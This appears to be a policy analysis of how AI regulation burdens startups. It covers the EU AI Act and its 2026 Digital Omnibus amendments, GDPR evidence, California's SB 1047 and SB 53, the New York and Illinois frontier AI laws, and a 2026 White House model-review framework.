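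Even a company that the AI Act does not regulate has to check whether it applies, and free compliance checkers are not yet a safe substitute for a lawyer. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkers and collected 48 reports from the eight that use questionnaires. The reports often failed to establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines most of the user's duties. Tao and colleagues concluded that the tools were suitable only for early orientation.

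Chatbots have similar limits. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about the Act to ordinary ChatGPT and to a version they had customised for SMEs. A lawyer judged 71 percent of the customised version's answers to be fully in line with the expected ones, against 70 percent for the ordinary version, so a founder using either would still need to know which answers to distrust. Both versions used GPT-5 as it was in January 2026, and newer models may do better.

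The cost estimates, including the €400,000 figure, also don't apply to companies such as Mistral that train general-purpose models. The Commission had not proposed separate duties for these models when Renda and colleagues did their work. The code of practice spells out the duties that developers now have, though those that release open weights under a free and open licence can skip much of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

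A startup that adapts someone else's model usually does not legally become a model developer. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a typical startup would use for adaptation. The startup may still be the provider of a high-risk system if it sells the result for recruitment or lending.

### The relief for small firms

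Article 62 of the AI Act requires EU countries to give eligible SMEs priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Countries must also offer training suited to small firms, provide channels for advice and questions, and help SMEs take part in writing standards. Assessment bodies must charge smaller providers lower fees.

How much this help saves a startup depends on how well each country provides it. A good answer from a regulator could save thousands of euros in legal fees, while a general webinar would save very little. The fee reduction applies only to companies that need an outside assessment, and it does not help with the compliance salary.

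Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that sandboxes turn regulation into an advantage for small companies. Regulators explain what the law requires, the documents produced in the sandbox can speed up the later assessment, and companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act. This is plausible for the companies admitted, but the number of places limits how many companies benefit.

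Other articles simplify the duties themselves. SMEs may use a shorter form for technical documentation, which assessment bodies must accept. Microenterprises, companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, may simplify parts of their quality system. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 146*, calls the quality system "one of the most costly obligations", but under the original Act a company with 50 staff could not use this relief.

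The Act also limits fines for SMEs. For breaking most high-risk duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while an SME can be fined only up to the lower of the two. A startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, slightly less than the yearly salary of the compliance employee in the 2021 study. Ignoring the law would still be risky, because regulators can order a product off the market.

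The lower cap on fines for SMEs is less useful to small developers of AI models. Under the Act as passed in 2024, fines for breaking the duties on general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the article that sets these fines has no lower cap for SMEs.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had begun. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the main high-risk deadline.

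Its clearest effect is delay. Duties for uses such as recruitment and education, originally due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys will apply from 2 August 2028. At the 2021 study's figure of €71,400 a year for continuing costs, a 16-month delay saves about €95,000 for a company that would otherwise have had to comply. The extra time may also let the standards committee finish its work, so startups don't have to pay lawyers to predict what the standards will require.

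The delay helps some companies more than others. A startup that prepared for the original date has already spent the money, while its slower rivals can wait. The Act also generally exempts high-risk products already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A product launched in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that a competitor launching in January 2028 must meet. This favours companies that are already selling, though the advantage may not last because software changes often.

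The Omnibus also extends relief to small mid-caps, companies too large to count as SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff and, in most cases, no more than €150 million in turnover. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* lists lighter registration and documentation duties and better access to sandboxes. The AI Office can now open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for SMEs, startups and small mid-caps, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. But EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to open their own, a year longer than before, so some of the help will arrive only months before the duties take effect.

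In November 2025 the Commission also proposed opening the simplified quality system to all SMEs. A company of 50 people would benefit far more from this than from a shorter form, provided the simplification reduced the work of maintaining the system as well as the paperwork of setting it up.

Two other changes may take some products out of the high-risk rules or reduce duplicate work. Under the amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. That should help companies whose AI only makes a machine more convenient to use. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough for it to limit overlapping AI Act duties.

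ACT, the app developers' trade group that Apple has helped fund, welcomes the Omnibus in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) as an answer to several of its members' concerns, but still sees gaps. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give Brussels more time. She is largely right about providers of high-risk software, since the expensive duties remain. The Omnibus changes even less for startups outside the high-risk category. For example, the duty to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text still began to apply in August 2026.

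### What happened after the GDPR

Nobody can yet measure the cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties because they have not taken effect. The nearest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, requires extensive records and allows fines based on turnover.

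Surveys collected by Renda and colleagues disagree widely about what companies spent on the GDPR. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, about half reported spending between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18 percent reported more. DataGrail, a company that sells privacy software, found that 74 percent of SMEs had spent over $100,000. The surveys covered different companies and costs, and DataGrail has a commercial interest in high estimates. Economists have tried to avoid these problems by comparing companies affected by the law with similar companies that were not.

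#### Costs and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. Relative to the Americans, the Europeans cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent. The researchers would expect cuts of this size if the law had made data about 20 percent more expensive.

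The effect on total production costs was far smaller, a rise of between 0.1 and 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of most companies' spending. An AI startup may spend much more of its budget on data and computing, so the same rise in data costs would raise its total costs more. But most of the AI Act's high-risk duties concern testing, records and supervision, and don't raise the cost of each stored file. The study therefore shows that a large rise in one cost can have little effect on total costs, but it is not a reliable guide to the cost of complying with the AI Act.

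*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries according to how much their industry sold to Europe. Companies exposed to the GDPR lost an average of 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice the average share of profits, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. A much lower figure, a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits, also circulates, so it is more certain that profits fell than how far they fell.

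A small rise in costs can cause an 8 percent fall in profits. If a company's profit is 5 percent of sales, a cost increase of 0.4 percent of sales removes 8 percent of that profit. The difference between large and small technology companies probably applies to AI better than the 8 percent figure does. Under either law, a large company can spread its legal work over more customers. But the GDPR affects almost every company with European customers, while the costliest AI Act duties affect a minority of products. Many AI startups also have no profits to lose, so the cost would make them run out of money sooner.

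#### Investment and new products

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European and American startups. In the months after the GDPR took effect, European startups closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less.

These are large effects over a short period. Investors may have waited to see how regulators would behave, in which case some of the money came later. There is similar uncertainty in AI, and repeated changes to the AI Act's deadlines may prolong it. But the comparison would be hard to repeat for AI, because a few American laboratories have raised so much money that American startups no longer make a good control group.

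In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

An app can be a hobby that earns nothing, and its developer may delete it rather than read a new law. A startup selling medical or recruitment software to businesses has more reason to stay, so the AI Act is unlikely to drive out a third of such products. The fall in new apps is more relevant. Janssen and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so some that never appeared would have become popular. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might decide not to build AI products that the Act would regulate. If companies do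 this, some of the missing products would probably have become popular too.

#### Market concentration

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of such suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers. Market concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share.

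This is probably the best guide to how the AI Act could give large companies an advantage, because it can happen even if small companies don't face higher costs. A hospital that worries about its own liability may choose Microsoft over a startup because it trusts Microsoft's lawyers. A certificate from an assessment body could help a startup earn that trust, which is one way the AI Act might work better than the GDPR, but startups that assess themselves won't have one.

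The overall effect on websites faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators examined most closely. This suggests that a law's effect on competition depends on enforcement as well as wording. It also means that a study of the AI Act's first weeks could be badly misleading about later years.

#### Why mid-sized firms may pay most

American evidence suggests that the smallest companies do not always bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, combined records of the jobs people held with descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate the share of each employer's wage bill spent on complying with regulation of every kind between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.34 percent. The share rose with the number of employees, peaked at around 500 and then fell.

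One likely reason is that many American rules exempt companies below a certain size, and regulators have little reason to inspect a company of eight people. Very large companies can spread the cost of compliance over a huge wage bill. A company of 500 no longer has the exemptions and lacks the same economies of scale.

The method may understate the burden on the smallest companies, because it counts employees but not the outside lawyers and accountants that small firms rely on. It also cannot count companies that never started. Unlike many American rules, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to companies of any size, with some simplification for small ones. The fixed costs in the 2021 study are therefore probably the better guide for a small provider of a high-risk product.

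The American result is more relevant to where relief should end. Under the original Act, a company lost its SME treatment at about 250 employees, well below the size at which Trebbi and his co-authors found the heaviest burden. The Omnibus covers that size by extending some relief to companies with up to 750 staff. It also moves the point at which a growing company loses its simplified duties, so a company with 740 employees now has a reason to hesitate before hiring ten more.

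## California's frontier AI laws and the states that followed

The AI Act applies to small companies but gives them some relief, whereas American state legislators have mostly tried to exempt them entirely from AI safety laws by covering only developers above a threshold of training computation, spending or revenue. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have regulated almost no startups directly, yet startups and their investors campaigned hard against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois have since adopted much the same law.

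### Whom SB 1047 covered

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and would have cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

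At a price of $1 for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, that run would cost $50 million, and the bill would apply only to runs of more than 2 × 10^26 operations. The cost test therefore automatically raised the compute threshold as computing got cheaper. At the original price, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs $30 million, far more than a typical startup spends on adapting a model.

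The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in spring 2024 was wider. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well, with no minimum training cost. A small company with an unusually efficient training method might have been covered, so some of the early alarm about the bill was justified.

### What the bill required

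Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance.

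For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The bill did not reduce these duties for small companies that crossed the thresholds. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also consider whether its safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A startup with one such model would in effect have needed a safety protocol as good as OpenAI's.

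Small firms might have done better on the bill's proposed Board of Frontier Models. The nine-member board would have approved the regulations, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. Members could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. This rule would have excluded a Google executive who owned Google shares, but not a founder whose startup fell below the bill's thresholds.

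### Why startups opposed it anyway

In June 2024 Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, sent legislators a protest letter signed by more than 100 founders. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill too. Wiener pointed out in an open letter to both investors that very few of the companies involved could have spent $100 million on a training run. But the opponents also worried about the companies that supply startups with models, and about what regulators might do later.

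Their best argument was that SB 1047 might lead Meta to stop releasing its most capable open-weight models. Many startups built products on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and adapt for free. Opponents read early versions of the bill as requiring a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, which is impossible once others have downloaded it. Training the largest Llama model of the time took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which was below the bill's threshold, so the bill threatened future models more than the ones startups already used.

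Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, which removed a requirement that was impossible to meet. Developers still had the difficult duty of taking reasonable care that modified copies would not enable critical harm. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, Meta's lawyers might still have advised against a release. However, this would have mattered only for a model that was seriously dangerous without its safeguards, and the bill was meant to discourage the release of such models. Nobody knew in 2024 whether the next Llama would be that dangerous.

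The final text also contained what was probably a drafting mistake that might have helped Meta. Read literally, the text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This left the original developer's responsibility for cheaper modifications unclear.

Startups that paid for access to models feared that large developers would make them accept legal liability. The final bill voided any contract term that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access, but it did not stop developers from raising prices or turning risky customers away. Any price increase would probably have been small. If compliance cost a developer $10 million a year and it had $1 billion in sales, a 1 percent increase would cover it. Losing access would have been much worse, and startups working in biology or cybersecurity had some reason to worry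 about that.

Opponents also expected the thresholds to fall, because a state agency would have revised the compute figures every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million and $10 million minimums, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. A startup that trained its own model for $20 million would have stayed exempt however low the agency set the compute threshold. The legislature could have lowered the minimums later, but the same is true of almost any law with an exemption.

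Founders had also objected that executives would have to sign compliance statements under penalty of perjury, and Wiener removed that provision in August. By then the bill posed little direct legal risk to the typical startup, but investors still had a reason to oppose it. Andreessen Horowitz owned stakes in Mistral and xAI, which wanted to train models on this scale. Venture capital firms also make most of their money from the few companies that become enormous, and those companies are the most likely to cross the bill's threshold.

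OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which does not fit the theory that large companies wanted safety rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic concluded after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill.

### The veto

Newsom's main concern was which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). He argued that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, while smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous could escape them, so a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes in its analysis of SB 53.

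This was an awkward victory for startups, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a law based on a model's capabilities or uses, regardless of who built it. Such a law would cover many more small companies than SB 1047 would have. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, summarises a related worry among critics that a threshold based on computing power would become obsolete, catching routine development while missing small models that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing power.

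### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for a better approach. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. Most of the authors were academics, but at least one of the group's leaders was sympathetic to startups. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 and co-founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

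The group's approach was "trust but verify". As Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, frontier companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. SB 53 follows this approach and relies mainly on disclosure. It drops SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its shutdown and audit requirements.

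California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
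| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false about following its safety framework |
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Risks from using models internally | Not required | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
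| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of employees' rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Smaller developers have few obligations, and they can meet most of them with a model card, a document describing the model that developers often publish anyway. Employees can still sue a small frontier developer for retaliation, but the state cannot fine it for a missing report.

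SB 53 is also less strict with companies that modify models. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, and a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The law therefore doesn't cover a startup that adapts a downloaded model unless the adaptation alone exceeds that threshold.

The law also drops the $100 million cost test, so the compute threshold no longer rises as computing gets cheaper. More small companies will eventually be able to afford 10^26 operations, and then only the revenue threshold will protect them from the heavier duties. The legislature chose this deliberately. In the law's findings, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but adds that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

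According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of a foundation model. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. This largely answers the startups' fear that an agency would lower the thresholds, but it also makes the thresholds slower to correct. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether the department can persuade the legislature.

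The department must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments, but the list does not name small companies separately. The experts who advise on implementing the law tend to come from the same few institutions. None of the writers and advisers who worked on *Trust but Verify* lists a startup affiliation. Since then, one has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives the incident reports. The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI give the large laboratories more people who know how the law was meant to work, though they do not show that the advice was biased.

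### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law because it had a $100 million cost test and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Losing the cost test was a disadvantage for small developers, but the law no longer covers a startup that distils a large model using little computing power.

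| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | The same | The same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
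| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, writes that the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 1047 had much less support from people generally wary of regulation.

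Because the laws are so similar, a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the others. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine goes further in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calling them a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. The sponsor of a Utah bill plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

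The largest difference is Illinois's audit requirement, which covers only large frontier developers. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Few people fit that description, so the first audits may be expensive.

New York had also passed an audit requirement, but it was later removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its requirement despite strong lobbying by technology companies, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. Most of the competitors that could least afford an audit are exempt, and the two laboratories will have to pay for audits themselves, which weakens any suspicion that they stayed out of the lobbying to raise competitors' costs. A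 developer with $600 million in revenue would have more reason to be suspicious, because it would pay much the same fixed costs as OpenAI.

### A startup crosses both thresholds

Suppose a startup trains a model with more than 10^26 operations in 2027. Its revenue is $40 million that year, $220 million in 2028 and $510 million in 2029.

The company is a frontier developer from the start of training. When it releases the model, it publishes the basic facts in its model card. It also tells its safety staff about their whistleblower rights and reports any serious incident. A capable employee could probably do the routine work in a few days per release.

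On 1 January 2030 the startup becomes a large frontier developer, even if its model has not changed, because California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It must now publish a safety framework, assess risks under it, send the state regular summaries and provide an anonymous reporting channel. California's law gives it no grace period. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before it must retain an auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so this startup would need one by about 1 April.

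As a hypothetical example, suppose the lighter duties cost $100,000 a year, the full set costs $5 million, and the company's profit before these costs is 10 percent of revenue. At $500 million in revenue, it keeps $49.9 million after compliance costs. One more sale puts it over the threshold and cuts its profit to about $45 million. It would need $549 million in revenue to make $49.9 million again, so a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $549 million would make more profit by selling less and staying at the threshold.

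A company that doubles its revenue every year will often pass this range too quickly for the incentive to matter much. The incentive matters more for a slow-growing company, such as an older developer that has fallen behind the leaders. It can't avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

Phasing in the duties would make the jump smaller. A legislature could require the framework in the first year above the threshold, the regular risk summaries in the second and an audit in the third. The total yearly cost would still reach $5 million, but the company would have time to hire people and find an auditor.

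Duties could also rise with revenue instead of time. If the compliance cost grew steadily from $100,000 at $500 million in revenue to $5 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would add about one cent of compliance cost and ten cents of profit, so the company would always gain by growing. Gradual duties are harder to write into law, since a company can't publish half a framework, but audits could be less frequent for companies just above the threshold.

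Any phase-in has a drawback for safety. A model doesn't become more dangerous when its developer's revenue passes $500 million, so every delay leaves the public knowing less about a model that may already be as powerful as those of larger rivals. SB 53 already has this drawback because it exempts small frontier developers from publishing a safety framework, although they may have the smallest safety teams.

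### How the thresholds go out of date

When the Biden administration first used a threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order, no model on the market had exceeded it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

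The center's €31 billion estimate of the AI Act's cost assumed that every system was high-risk. The center also warns that a threshold covering so many models would impose frameworks, audits and reports on developers whose models are nowhere near dangerous. That overstates the problem for small developers, because the state laws require frameworks and audits only above the revenue threshold, and one company may own dozens of the 200 models. The lighter duties would spread to more small firms, but they cost little. The center does identify one real disadvantage of the American approach. A California startup that used 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model can't argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as a developer above the EU's compute threshold can.

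The thresholds may also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training, and distillation lets a small model gain much of a larger one's ability. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when answering questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. If the tenfold yearly fall in cost that Ball estimates came entirely from needing fewer operations, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^25 a year later, and any company could then build it without being covered.

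The center wants Congress to have federal experts write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track a model's danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but a small developer might not know whether the law covered it until it had trained and tested the model. With a compute threshold, it can know in advance. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that a revised definition would cover them.

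The revenue threshold would miss some well-funded laboratories. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have only the lighter duties. Anthropic has proposed that federal law also count a developer as large if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That would cover well-funded laboratories with few customers and still exempt nearly every startup.

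### Coverage and cost in 2026

The accounting firm KPMG writes in *State AI Safety Laws* that only a few companies may currently meet both thresholds. The law firm Thompson Coburn told clients in *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the Illinois law was not aimed at the AI tools most businesses build or customise. Startups that build on other companies' models fall almost entirely outside all three laws.

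There is much less evidence on what compliance has cost covered companies. California's SB 53 had been in force for 11 months by December 2026, and the other two laws had not yet taken effect. The first official reports on SB 53 are due in January 2027, but they are meant to cover safety incidents, whistleblowers and definitions, not compliance costs. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, fears that the quarterly summaries will become a formality because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Companies can propose another reasonable schedule, which should help if officials are flexible.

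Startup founders still say regulation is hurting them. At a New York roundtable in June 2026, run by Axios and sponsored by a startup lobby group, Dmitri Mirakyan of the startup Creed said he saw many attempts to use regulation to raise barriers to entry. Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, made a similar argument about smaller businesses and conflicting state rules. According to Keith, he gave age-verification laws as an example. Privacy and age-verification laws can apply to a company with ten employees and no model of its own, whereas the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois generally don't.

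## The White House review framework and accord of 2026

In summer 2026 the federal government set up its own review of frontier models. It has refused to publish the framework for that review, whereas a founder can read the laws of California, New York and Illinois to find out whether they apply. On 29 September the heads of six large companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Both the review and the accord are voluntary, and there is no sign that a small developer helped write either one.

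### The order of 2 June

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly tried to speed up AI development. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to only about 50 organisations because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities, and some officials began to press for government reviews. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

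An early draft of an executive order would have made a 90-day review mandatory. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order could weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

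According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, several agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Other customers get it later, so a developer could wait more than 30 days before selling it widely.

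The threshold for a covered model is also classified. The government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A small laboratory can't predict how its model will score on a test it has never seen, although it can calculate whether a training run will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws.

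The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, though it lets developers help choose them. It also states that it creates no mandatory licence or preclearance. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework "voluntary in form" but warns of mandatory implications.

### Ninety minutes' notice

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without the company's consent. It gave Anthropic ninety minutes to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all users worldwide. The government later let an undisclosed group of organisations, reportedly about 100, use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew the directive on 30 June.

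Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its forthcoming models to vetted partners. Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026) recount these events in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a court filing for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the framework's release. The directive was not based on the June order, but a laboratory that saw what happened to Anthropic may think it safer to accept a review than to decline one.

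The suspension also affected startups that had no part in these talks. Legion, a very small company that makes software for litigators, was a paying Anthropic customer. Its founder learned of the directive when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a development session. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement for the same lawsuit, describes 18 days without the company's best development model while four large projects were under way. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, so its customers did not lose service.

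Legion was not among the organisations that regained Mythos 5 early, and Rothrock still doesn't know how the government chose them. The company's other software developers are in Canada, so any future restriction based on nationality could affect most of its engineers.

### Who attended the briefing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the 1 August deadline. A White House official told Axios that the administration had finished on time and was talking to "many more" companies than those three. On 4 August, the day of the industry briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even these three companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports may be right, since the companies could have commented on a draft without seeing the final text.

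Reports conflict on whether small companies attended the briefing. That evening, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later, the same magazine's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a source as saying that only a handful of companies were in the room. Semafor also reported that officials had briefed a handful of firms. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

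These accounts can be reconciled. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to "meetings" in the plural, so some small companies may have attended one session but not another. "Smaller" may also have meant smaller than Microsoft. All the reports rely on anonymous sources, but none names a small company that attended, even though Gold had another month to find one. Small developers were therefore probably excluded in general, though a few may have attended.

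Officials said at the briefing that they would not publish the framework. Semafor reported that companies absent from the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about the framework. If so, the framework would mostly cover companies that already had close contact with the government.

### What leaked

Some of the contents reached the press within hours. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various officials conduct the review instead of a single agency. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access.

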